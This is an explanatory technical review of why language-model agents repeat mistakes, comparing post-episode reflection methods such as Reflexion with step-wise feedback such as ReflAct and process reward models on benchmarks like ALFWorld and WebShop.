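# Reflection after an episode and feedback at each step: why language-model agents repeat mistakes

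## What separates reflection after an episode from feedback at each step?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, by repeatedly reading an observation, choosing an action, and reading the result. Agents often repeat mistakes, and developers have tried to prevent this in two broad ways. Episode-level reflection gives the agent a written diagnosis after an attempt ends, which it reads during later attempts. Step-wise feedback arrives during the attempt, early enough to affect the next action.

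A step is one action and the observation that follows it. An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a limit on the number of steps. Its trajectory is the record of everything the agent observed and did. When an agent attempts the same task several times, with the environment reset in between, each attempt is called a trial.

### The agent cycle and ReAct

Picture an agent looking for a mug in a house it has never seen. It opens a drawer, reads that the drawer is empty, and must choose again. All it has to go on is its context, the text the model reads before it chooses its next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step t as

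cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The agent is then a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in the light of that context. The model's weights stay as they were throughout. So a fact like "drawer 1 is empty" can influence the next action only through the context, and its presence there guarantees nothing. In one of the paper's examples the agent keeps trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink basin, though the context shows that the basin does not contain one.

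ReAct lets the model write thoughts between its actions. Each thought is added to the context the model reads at the next step, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. The model might use a thought to split the goal into parts, or to note that it has checked the drawers and should check the desk next. It learns the format from a few human-written worked examples in the prompt. Google's PaLM-540B solved 71% of a set of household tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts.

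Researchers disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can hurt performance. When a method built on ReAct gains or loses against a ReAct baseline, the difference may therefore partly reflect which examples were in the prompt.

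### Three test environments

Three simulated environments come up again and again in this research.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned a simulated household into a text game with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. The tasks often require searching drawers and cabinets. The standard test on unfamiliar rooms has 134 games. When an action fails or changes nothing, the game replies only "Nothing happens".

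*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks drawn from the elementary-school science curriculum. In one, the agent must find a metal fork, wire it into a circuit with a light bulb, and put it in a blue box if it conducts electricity or a green box if it does not. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent meets subgoals, so the environment can give feedback during an episode.

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) filled a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent types searches, clicks through pages, picks options such as size or colour, and buys something. It receives a reward only when it makes the purchase, which ends the episode.

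### Four ways in which feedback can differ

Timing is the difference that gives this subject its shape, but it seldom varies alone.

Feedback can come before the next action or after the episode has ended, and this timing determines how much information the judge has. During the episode, the judge sees only the steps so far. Afterwards, it sees the whole trajectory and usually the outcome signal, which is the verdict on the episode as a whole. It must then work out which of perhaps fifty steps caused the failure, a problem known as credit assignment. One experiment in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used this difference in information. A small model rated each step from the trajectory up to that point, and the larger model that taught it graded those ratings using the complete trajectory.

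Feedback can come from the environment, the agent itself or a separate model. The environment produces some feedback unprompted, such as the message "Nothing happens" or a rising ScienceWorld score. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent assesses itself by writing a reflection after a failed trial. A separate model could be a process reward model, which developers train to score single steps. It may be larger than the agent, or trained on data that the agent was not trained on.

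Feedback can take the form of text or a score. Text such as "Try the desk" can name an alternative, which a score of −0.1 can't do. The same signal can also take both forms. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the agent writes a short reason before each action and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. The agent reads this text while acting, and during training the label is converted to +0.1, 0 or −0.1.

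Feedback in the context of the current episode is lost when the environment resets for a new episode. Stored memory survives the reset because a program saves the text and copies it into the context of later episodes. Shinn and colleagues call the trajectory short-term memory and the saved reflections long-term memory. Feedback can also change the model's weights through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

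*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts dozens of methods along nearly the same lines, but its treatment of timing is too coarse for the question here. It separates learning during a task from learning between tasks, and puts Reflexion in the first group with AdaPlanner, which revises its plan mid-episode. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also groups the two together. This grouping is reasonable for studying whether an agent will improve on a given task, but not for studying repeated mistakes, because it hides the reset, when an agent that stores nothing loses everything it has learned.

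A fair comparison of timing would have the same model write the same kind of text in both conditions, present it to the agent in the same way, and change only when the agent receives it. If a study instead compares an agent's own end-of-episode reflections with step-by-step advice from a much stronger model, and the advice works better, the adviser's strength could explain the whole result. Even the fairer design can't isolate timing perfectly, because a diagnosis written after the episode has to be carried over after a reset and will usually draw on the outcome.

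An agent that reflects after failure also gets another attempt, which sometimes succeeds by luck. *LEAF* (2026), which tests how robots controlled by an agent recover from errors, accounts for this by measuring the success rate within three attempts with and without memory of the earlier ones. The difference between the two rates is the benefit of remembering. The same comparison would work in text environments. A step-wise method needs a similar check, because it usually makes extra model calls within each episode.

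### Three kinds of repeated mistake

In the earlier example, the mug the agent is looking for is on the desk. The agent opens drawer 1 five times, finding it empty each time, until it runs out of steps. The environment resets, and on the second trial the agent goes straight to drawer 1 and opens it again. Later, while looking for a spoon in another house, it returns to a cupboard it has just found empty.

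The five openings are a loop, in which the agent repeats an action, or a short cycle of actions, within one episode. The return to drawer 1 after the reset is recurrence on the next trial. The mistake with the cupboard in the second house is recurrence on a new task. An agent needs different information to avoid each. During the loop, everything it needs is already in the context. After the reset, it needs a stored record that drawer 1 is empty. In the second house, that record is useless, and could mislead the agent if the spoon is in that house's drawer 1. Only the general lesson, to move on from places already searched, helps there.

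Loops are the easiest to count because a program can find them in the trajectory, but researchers disagree on the threshold. Shinn and colleagues stop an ALFWorld episode when the same action has brought the same response for more than three cycles. Wang and colleagues record a loop in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld when an action occurs at least five times in a row or makes up at least half of all steps, and in WebShop when the agent issues the same search at least three times. Opening the drawer four times in a long episode would therefore count as a loop under the first rule but not the second. Rules about consecutive actions also miss an agent that alternates between the drawer and a shelf. *MemArbiter* (2026) adds a second measure for that case, which checks whether the same pair of observation and action has appeared earlier in the episode. Step limits also affect all these counts. Wang and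 colleagues allow 50 steps in ALFWorld but only 15 in WebShop, so an agent has fewer chances to loop in WebShop.

Recurrence on the next trial needs a record of what the first trial revealed. Someone has to mark the error, then check whether the agent commits it again when it has the opportunity. The nearest published measure is the Error Recurrence Rate that Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, use for agents in simulated homes. In one group of tasks, the agent's history shows a failed attempt to open a locked drawer, and a later task tempts it to try that drawer again. For each episode i the measure takes

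min(1, Eᵢ / max(1, Kᵢ)),

where Eᵢ is the number of distinct errors that return and Kᵢ the number of decisions that depend on memory, and then averages over episodes. An agent that repeats one known error across two such decisions scores 0.5. The denominator is the valuable part, because an agent that never gets near the drawer has not shown that it learned anything. The setting differs a little from a true second trial, since the later task need not be the one that failed.

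For new tasks, the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same mistake. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a language model propose the cause of a failure, then building "sibling tasks" that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject matter, data or output format. For the mug, these might be three other houses, each with an empty container near the start. Another language model then judges whether the error came back. If there are at least three siblings and the error returns in at least two thirds of them, the paper attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If it never returns, the paper classes it as specific to the task.

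A method that takes less work is to compare written diagnoses of the failures. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports 142 failures in a run of 500 tasks and treats two as related when their diagnoses score high enough on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Of the 142 failures, 115 had a related failure later in the run, even though the system kept adapting in between. This figure is hard to interpret because some diagnoses among 142 failures on similar tasks will resemble each other anyway, and because the count leaves out every occasion on which the agent met the same difficulty and got past it.

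### Why a success rate measures none of them

An agent can open the empty drawer five times, happen to go to the desk at step 40, and succeed. Another can fail without repeating anything because it ran out of steps during a long but sensible search. The first run raises the success rate and the second lowers it, even though only the first agent repeated a mistake. Huang and colleagues give an example from office work, where a report can be missing because the calculation was too hard for the agent or because the agent finished the calculation but stopped before saving the file. These two failures need entirely different fixes, although the outcome is the same.

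Partial credit does not fix this. In WebShop, the score is roughly the share of the customer's requirements that the purchase meets. If someone asks for a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue for under 90 dollars, a shoe that meets every requirement except the colour scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It counts as a failure in the success rate, which requires a full score. Both numbers depend only on the shoe, so they don't show whether the agent ran one search or the same search nine times.

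Averaging across trials also loses information. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that mean success cannot separate an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their measure of outcome consistency can. It is (2p − 1)² for a task the agent solves in a share p of its runs. Of two agents with a 50% success rate, one that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Even so, consistent failure on one task is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that consistency across different tasks does not track accuracy the way consistency on a single task tends to.

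Success and repetition can rise together. When Wang and colleagues added step-wise self-assessment to three small open models in WebShop, without any training, success went up for all three, in the best case from 11.3% to 17.6%. Among the failed episodes, the share in which the agent hastily bought something without selecting any required attribute fell from 69.1% to 21.6%. But the share in which it got stuck repeating the same search rose from 17.5% to 67.8%. More than four fifths of episodes still failed, so the drop in the number of failures is too small to explain this increase.

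## How does Reflexion learn from a failed episode?

Reflexion has the agent reflect after an episode, without changing the model's weights. Shinn and colleagues call it verbal reinforcement learning because the written diagnosis guides learning, as a numerical reward does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components. The actor is the agent, which in the ALFWorld experiments was GPT-3 with a ReAct prompt and two worked examples. The evaluator judges the trajectory. Shinn and colleagues call it a model, but it can be as simple as a comparison with the correct answer or a few lines of code. The self-reflection model is a language model instructed to diagnose failures.

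1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory τₖ.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, rₖ = E(τₖ). If the score counts as a pass, the process ends.
3. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads τₖ, rₖ and the reflections already in memory, and writes a new reflection sₖ.
4. The program adds sₖ to the memory, resets the environment and starts trial k + 1.

In the notation used earlier for ReAct, Reflexion changes the agent's rule for choosing actions from π(aₜ | cₜ) to π(aₜ | cₜ, m), where m is the memory.

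Shinn and colleagues usually limit the memory to between one and three reflections so that the text fits into the model's context. In ALFWorld they keep the last three, so an agent on its twelfth trial reads what it wrote after trials 9, 10 and 11. If it found the mug in trial 2, it loses that information unless it repeated it in later reflections.

ALFWorld signals success but not failure, so Reflexion needs another way to detect when an attempt has gone wrong. Shinn and colleagues tried asking a language model. They also tried a simple rule that ends the attempt and triggers a reflection when the agent gets into a loop or takes more than 30 actions.

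Reflexion can detect a loop during an episode, but the advice this prompts takes effect only after a reset. When the agent keeps opening the empty drawer 1, a single line telling it to try the desk might be enough to save the attempt. Reflexion ends the attempt instead, and the agent reads its advice back at the starting position with nothing in its hands. It must then repeat any finding, washing or heating it had already done. The reset does undo mistakes the agent could not have undone itself, but it requires an environment that can return to the start, such as a simulated kitchen, rather than a shop that has already charged someone's card.

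### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the method with a task where the agent must use a desk lamp to examine a mug. The room has two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look.

In the first trial, the agent plans to find a mug and then a lamp. After searching the drawers, it reaches desk 1, where the game lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, then writes that it needs to find a lamp and should start with desk 1, although it is already there. When it tries to go to desk 1, the game replies "Nothing happens", so it goes to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It writes that it has found a lamp and tries twice to use it, but gets "Nothing happens" both times, and the trial ends in failure.

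In its reflection, the agent writes that it searched in the wrong order: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there at the start of the next trial.

In the second trial the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. It still deals with the mug before the lamp, the order it had blamed in its reflection. The first trial failed because the agent walked away from the lamp and then tried to use it from another desk, not because of the order. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless accept the agent's explanation and describe the failure as inefficient planning that the agent later recognised.

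The fact about desk 1 helped, but the general advice is doubtful, because the agent has to bring the mug to the lamp. If the two are in different places, an agent that looks for the lamp first must find it, go and find the mug, and come back. A correct diagnosis would have been something like "use the lamp at the desk where you saw it".

This is only one trace, presumably chosen because it is short and clear, but it shows why success on the next trial shouldn't be taken as proof that the reflection was right. A note saying only where the lamp was would probably have worked just as well, and a copy of the failed trajectory might have too.

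### Results in ALFWorld and HotPotQA

The results date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models behind them. In ALFWorld, the agent with the simple stopping rule solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. Shinn and colleagues reported a gain of 22 percentage points over their baseline. The baseline was the same ReAct agent with the same stopping rule and resets but no reflection to read, which made it a fair comparison for ruling out luck. The baseline stopped improving between trials 6 and 7.

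The count of 130 is cumulative and includes every task the agent solved in at least one trial, so the agent would not necessarily solve 97% of the tasks on a single attempt.

The agent improved most between the first two trials and more slowly after that. Shinn and colleagues see two reasons for the improvement. Sometimes the agent makes an early mistake that is easy to identify afterwards, such as believing that it holds an object it never picked up. The plain ReAct agent still made such errors in 22% of the tasks at the end, while Reflexion removed almost all of them. Other tasks have too many cupboards and shelves to search in one attempt, and the agent uses its memory to spread the search over several. This second use gives an agent with a limit of 30 actions a longer search, which is closer to keeping notes than to learning from a mistake.

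HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, provided a cleaner test of whether the written diagnosis matters. Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant passages, so it only had to reason about them. They compared an agent that saw its most recent failed trajectory with one that also wrote a reflection on it. The reflection added 8 points. Their HotPotQA experiments used 100 questions, so the gain was about eight questions, and answering from a given passage involves no sequence of actions. They did not run the same comparison in ALFWorld, so their results don't show how often a case like the desk lamp needs a diagnosis.

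HotPotQA also gives the best evidence that retrying alone does little. Shinn and colleagues ran the models with enough randomness for answers to vary between attempts, but the baseline agents never solved a question they had got wrong the first time.

Reflexion did not help a weak open model, starchat-beta, which solved 26% of the short programming problems in HumanEval both with and without it. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only larger, stronger models can state useful corrections. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one weak model on one benchmark, but the conclusion fits Reflexion's design, in which the same kind of model that failed has to explain the failure.

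### The failure in WebShop

Shinn and colleagues also tried Reflexion on 100 WebShop tasks. They stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving, and they report that its reflections were not helpful.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the WebShop result to the task demanding more varied exploration than the agent could manage. In ALFWorld, the agent can see the available actions in its observations, so if a lamp is not on one desk, it can try another. In WebShop, it has to invent a search query, and the shop's search engine may misinterpret an ambiguous phrase. HotPotQA also requires searching, but they argue that Wikipedia offers more varied articles and requires less precise queries. The agent settled into a poor approach in WebShop, and in their view escaping it would have taken "extremely creative behavior".

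This is plausible, though the experiment does not isolate exploration from other differences between the environments, such as how much a failed attempt reveals. In a failed ALFWorld search, the agent learns facts that stay true after the reset, such as which drawers are empty. A bad purchase in WebShop rules out one product among 1.18 million, and may give no hint of which search words would have found the right one.

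### How much a verdict can reveal

The difficulty of credit assignment can be put in numbers. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning the outcome of an episode provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. For an agent that succeeds one time in ten, it is 0.47 bits.

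If one faulty step caused the failure, and each of the 30 steps in the episode is equally likely to be the one, identifying it takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits of information. The verdict provides at most 1 bit, so at least 3.9 bits must come from elsewhere.

The shortfall in this example is even larger. The episode would have failed whichever of the 30 steps was at fault, so the verdict doesn't help identify the faulty step, and all 4.9 bits must come from another source. A useful reflection must also propose a better action. If the faulty step had 16 equally likely alternatives, choosing the right one would take another 4 bits.

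*LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on cheaper ways to train models, applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. It estimates that, with a common family of training methods, a model learns a roughly constant amount of information from each episode, even if the episode is thousands of words long. At one bit per attempt, training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each gives the model only 320,000 bits to learn.

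Reflexion can learn more than one bit from each episode because a language model reads the whole trajectory and can combine the observations with what it already knows. In the desk lamp example, the observations show that the lamp is on desk 1 and that using it from desk 2 does nothing. The model also has the general knowledge that people normally have to be near a lamp to switch it on. Together these are enough to identify the faulty step, but the reflection named the wrong one.

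Recent tests suggest that models still often fail to identify the step that caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. The transcripts came from Who&When, a benchmark built mostly around teams of cooperating agents. On the 28 longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right step in 7 (25%), Claude Opus 5 in 10 (36%) and Claude Opus 4.8 in 11 (39%). Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Twenty-eight transcripts are too few to rank the models. On shorter transcripts, which averaged nine steps, the same models scored between 46% and 51%.

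Some of the difficulty is that a model's internal activations can contain information about the faulty step that its written answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models to predict which step was at fault. On the short transcripts, the classifier for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the faulty step 48% of the time, while the best of three methods of prompting the model for a written answer found it 14% of the time. The gap is large, though the comparison is not quite even because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples.

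Results also depend heavily on the benchmark and on what counts as a correct answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three other recent models on 184 failures from Who&When. When the models read the whole transcript and answered directly, they found the exact step 15% to 18% of the time and came within one step about 46% of the time. A near miss may be good enough for a reflection, because neighbouring steps often belong to the same stretch of work. On 300 text trajectories from a newer benchmark with planted errors, the same direct approach found the exact step 68% to 72% of the time, perhaps because planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

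Deng and colleagues propose a more structured diagnosis. Their method first maps which later steps used the results of which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forward to check whether their effects reached the final answer. Finally, a model judges whether correcting each candidate step would have turned the failure into a success. This raised exact accuracy on Who&When to between 49% and 53%. In the desk lamp example, the last check would have ruled out the order of the search as the cause, because the agent could have succeeded in the first trial by using the lamp as soon as it had the mug.

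*BenchTrace* (2026) finds that a reflection helps an agent avoid a failure when it identifies the wrong step and correctly explains why that step was wrong. It also finds that identifying the right step but explaining the error incorrectly may mislead the agent. Explanations can be badly wrong. *MAR* (2025) describes a reflection that made up a new specification for a programming task, and in *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found 16 ALFWorld tasks in which none of 121 reflections named the correct object.

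### Does reflection need an outside verdict?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the best-known objection to methods of this kind in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They argue that the gains depend on telling the model whether its answer was right. In several experiments, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. When Huang and colleagues removed this check and let the models decide whether to revise, the gains disappeared.

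With the check, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% on the HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. Without it, accuracy stayed at 49% after one round of revision and fell to 43% after two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the check raised accuracy from 95.5% to 97.5%, while two rounds of unchecked revision lowered it to 89%. Huang and colleagues explain that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, so they changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

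An identity in Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why the check matters so much. Let A be the accuracy before revision, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH.

With a reliable outside verdict, H is zero because the program never reopens a right answer, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Without the verdict, the outcome depends on the model's initial accuracy. In Zhang's tests, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. It gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that started at 90% with the same two rates would lose almost 14 points.

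The objection applies to Reflexion's experiments to different degrees. HotPotQA had a full outside verdict because the program checked each answer against the correct one. ALFWorld had one too, since the game reports success and the stopping rule only determined when to give up. An outside verdict was also available in WebShop, which scores every purchase, but reflection did not help there.

The verdict alone does not explain Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA and ALFWorld. The baseline agents also retried only the tasks they had failed, so they benefited from the same verdicts, but they improved much less or not at all. Huang and colleagues showed that reflection needs a verdict to be safe, not that it adds nothing once a verdict is available.

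In the programming experiments, only part of the feedback came from outside the model. The model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them. The test results were external, but the expected answers were the model's own, so a wrong test could fail a correct program or pass a faulty one. With Reflexion, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval in Python but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests, 16% were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

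The Reflexion paper also tests the method's parts separately, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of these unaided and 68% with Reflexion. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when to stop and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the results suggest that the improvement depended on having both tests and reflection. The harm from reflecting without tests is also what Huang and colleagues would expect.

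Later work has weakened but not overturned the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper. Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In the other cases it often rose, once by almost 28 points. The wording of the prompt also mattered, and on BoolQ, prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

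The type of task seems to explain much of this variation. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found the largest and most consistent gains on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. The model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a long formula holds, and it can check a proposed solution clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on these puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fell from 35% to 34.5% because it changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. Across the subtasks of that benchmark, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check.

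None of these later tests involved an agent acting in a simulated house or an online shop. Such an agent has an advantage over a model that only rereads its own answer, because every action returns an observation that the model did not write. The observation "Nothing happens" is outside evidence that the last action failed, though it does not show whether the whole episode will succeed, and the agent receives it while it can still try something else.

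## How can an agent be guided at each step?

An agent that reads "Nothing happens" can still change course if something makes it notice the message. The agent can assess its own position before every action, or a separate model can score the actions it might take. Both approaches act on every step, while some other methods intervene less often, revising a plan every few steps or backing up after a failed check.

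### Self-assessment in ReflAct

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) changed what a ReAct agent writes before it acts. Their ReAct prompt tells the agent to think about its current condition and plan its future actions. The ReflAct prompt tells it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" and then output an action. The method adds no second model, no memory and no extra model calls.

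The worked examples in the ReAct and ReflAct prompts show the difference. The task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, and the agent has just opened cabinet 2 and seen one. In the ReAct example, the agent writes, "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." In the ReflAct example, it writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which "brings me closer to completing the task of placing it on the toilet". The agent takes the bottle in both examples, but only the ReAct text states that action in advance. In the ReflAct example, the agent describes its location and progress, then has to work out the action from that description.

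The wording matters because the agent follows its own text closely. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is zero when the agent is certain of one action and rises as the probability spreads over more actions. For Llama-3.1-8B on 134 ALFWorld tasks, the average was 1.23 without written thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct thoughts. A sound thought makes the right action more likely, but a bad one can lead the agent to ignore facts in its context. In one task, an agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle from cabinet 1 and put it back. Its next thought led it back to cabinet 1, and it got stuck in a loop. When Kim and colleagues replaced that thought with a reflection on the state and the goal, the agent looked elsewhere and succeeded.

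Another of their examples resembles the desk lamp episode. An agent standing at a countertop tries to cool a lettuce with the fridge, and the game returns "Nothing happens". The agent writes that it needs to be at the fridge, goes there and cools the lettuce. It lost one action to the mistake, while the Reflexion agent lost a whole episode after trying to use a lamp from the wrong desk.

Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2024. Their third environment, Jericho, is a collection of text adventure games, and they used 20 of them. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ReAct first and ReflAct second.

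| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 57.8 | 20 → 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 → 66.4 | 37.0 → 37.0 | 15 → 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 → 83.6 | 53.1 → 58.8 | 10 → 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 → 60.5 | 27.5 → 33.2 | 0 → 10 |

ReflAct never did worse, but its gains varied widely. In ALFWorld, the smallest model doubled its success rate, while the 70-billion-parameter model solved only three more of the 134 tasks. In Jericho, a difference of five percentage points corresponds to a single game.

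To find out what produced the gain, Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B just name its state, its goal or both. In ALFWorld, the agent completed 28.4% of tasks when it named its state and 20.9% when it named its goal, compared with 29.1% for ReAct. Naming both gave 29.9%, one task more than ReAct. Adding a thought about the next action raised this to 39.6%, compared with 60.5% for ReflAct. In ScienceWorld, all four variants did worse than ReAct, and naming only the state gave 13.3%, compared with ReAct's 27.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits from working out how its state bears on its goal, and that naming them is not enough.

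Part of the gain could also come from how often the prompts have each agent write. In the ALFWorld examples, the ReAct agent writes three thoughts for six actions, while the ReflAct agent writes a reflection before each of the six. This difference may matter because ReAct is sensitive to its worked examples. In the ScienceWorld examples, both agents write before every action, and the gains there were smaller. But frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the variants that only named the state or goal presumably wrote at every step too.

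More basically, self-assessment adds no new facts about the environment. The agent writes its reflection from the context and its general knowledge, so the reflection can't reveal what is in a drawer the agent hasn't opened. It can only remind the agent of what it has already seen. That helps when the agent is stuck in a loop and the context already holds everything it needs, which explains the soap example. It helps much less when the agent has searched sensibly and run out of ideas.

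Kim and colleagues suggest adding an external verifier to check the agent's reflections. They also tested outside help by pairing a ReAct agent with a model trained to supply knowledge about the environment. The agent improved but still performed worse than ReflAct, and performance fell when the supplied knowledge replaced the agent's thoughts altogether.

### Promise and progress

A process reward model can add information that the context lacks about how similar situations turned out in earlier episodes. Much of the early work on these models dealt with mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's actions are seldom so clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong link, for example, can press the back button and lose almost nothing. They therefore judge an action by how it changes the agent's chances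 of success.

"Promise" is the reward the agent can expect at the end of the episode if it takes action aₜ in context cₜ and then carries on as usual. When success earns 1 and failure 0, this is simply the chance of success. Reinforcement learning researchers write it as Q(cₜ, aₜ). "Progress" is the difference the action makes:

A(cₜ, aₜ) = Q(cₜ, aₜ) − V(cₜ),

where V(cₜ) is the expected reward before the agent has chosen an action. If an action always has the same result, V(cₜ) equals the promise of the previous action, so progress is the change in promise from one step to the next.

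Xi and colleagues argue that a scorer trained on promise alone will undervalue steps such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment there. A perfectly accurate estimate of promise would already give credit for logging in, because it looks ahead to the end of the episode. But real scorers are inaccurate, and an error that is small next to the overall chance of success may be large next to the effect of one action. AgentPRM therefore penalises both kinds of error in training. If Mₜ is the model's score for a step and Q̂ₜ is its label, the loss is

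½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²,

with β set to 1. The first term asks for the right level and the second for the right change. The model still produces a single number per step. Performance fell when Xi and colleagues removed the second term.

### Where the labels come from

A scorer learns from labelled steps, but paying people to label thousands of long episodes is expensive. Developers can instead return the environment to a particular step, let the agent continue to the end several times, and count the successes.

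In an invented example, an agent holding a mug at desk 1, where the lamp it needs also stands, walks to desk 2. Six of 8 continuations from just before the walk succeed, but only 2 of 8 from just after it do. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so progress is −0.5 and the walk is a likely mistake. The estimate applies only to this agent, since a better one might walk straight back with almost the same chance of success as before.

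Eight continuations are a small sample. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n continuations is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 0.15 for both estimates here and 0.22 for the difference between them. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose instead that no action in a 30-step episode made any difference and the chance of success stayed at 0.5 throughout. Two sets of eight continuations would still show a drop of at least 0.5 about 4% of the time, or roughly once per episode. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, and eight per step are already costly. A 30-step episode would need 240 of them, with well over 3,000 further actions if they all ran to the step limit.

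How developers turn counts into labels also matters. A common rule in mathematics labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both estimates in the example would become 1, so the labels would no longer show the mistake. With 16 continuations, even an action that leaves the agent a 10% chance of success gets the label 1 about 81% of the time. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) finds that, in mathematics, scores based on sampled continuations hardly differ between correct and incorrect steps.

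Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, keeps the average instead. Choudhury also called the method AgentPRM, but it makes its labels differently. The agent plays each task many times from the start, and a program groups the episodes that share exactly the same history up to and including a given action. The label for that action is

Q̂(c, a) = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n,

where n is the number of episodes in the group and each R is the reward that followed, reduced slightly for delay. Nobody has to put the environment back into the middle of an episode. The weakness is that long histories seldom repeat exactly, so many labels rest on very few episodes.

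Xi and colleagues avoid extra continuations by using temporal-difference estimates, which build labels partly from the scorer's own later predictions. If the small discount for delay is left out, their label works out as

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ + λ(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ) + λ²(Mₜ₊₂ − Mₜ₊₁) + …,

with the actual outcome in place of the final score. Each step thus keeps its current score, corrected by everything that happened to the score afterwards. The setting λ controls how much distant changes count, and Xi and colleagues use 0.95. Suppose the scorer gives one step 0.7 and the next 0.3, and the episode then fails. The first step's new label is 0.7 − 0.38 − 0.27, or about 0.05. Had the episode succeeded, the label would have been about 0.95. In short episodes the outcome therefore dominates, and the scorer has to see many episodes before a good step in an unlucky attempt recovers its standing.

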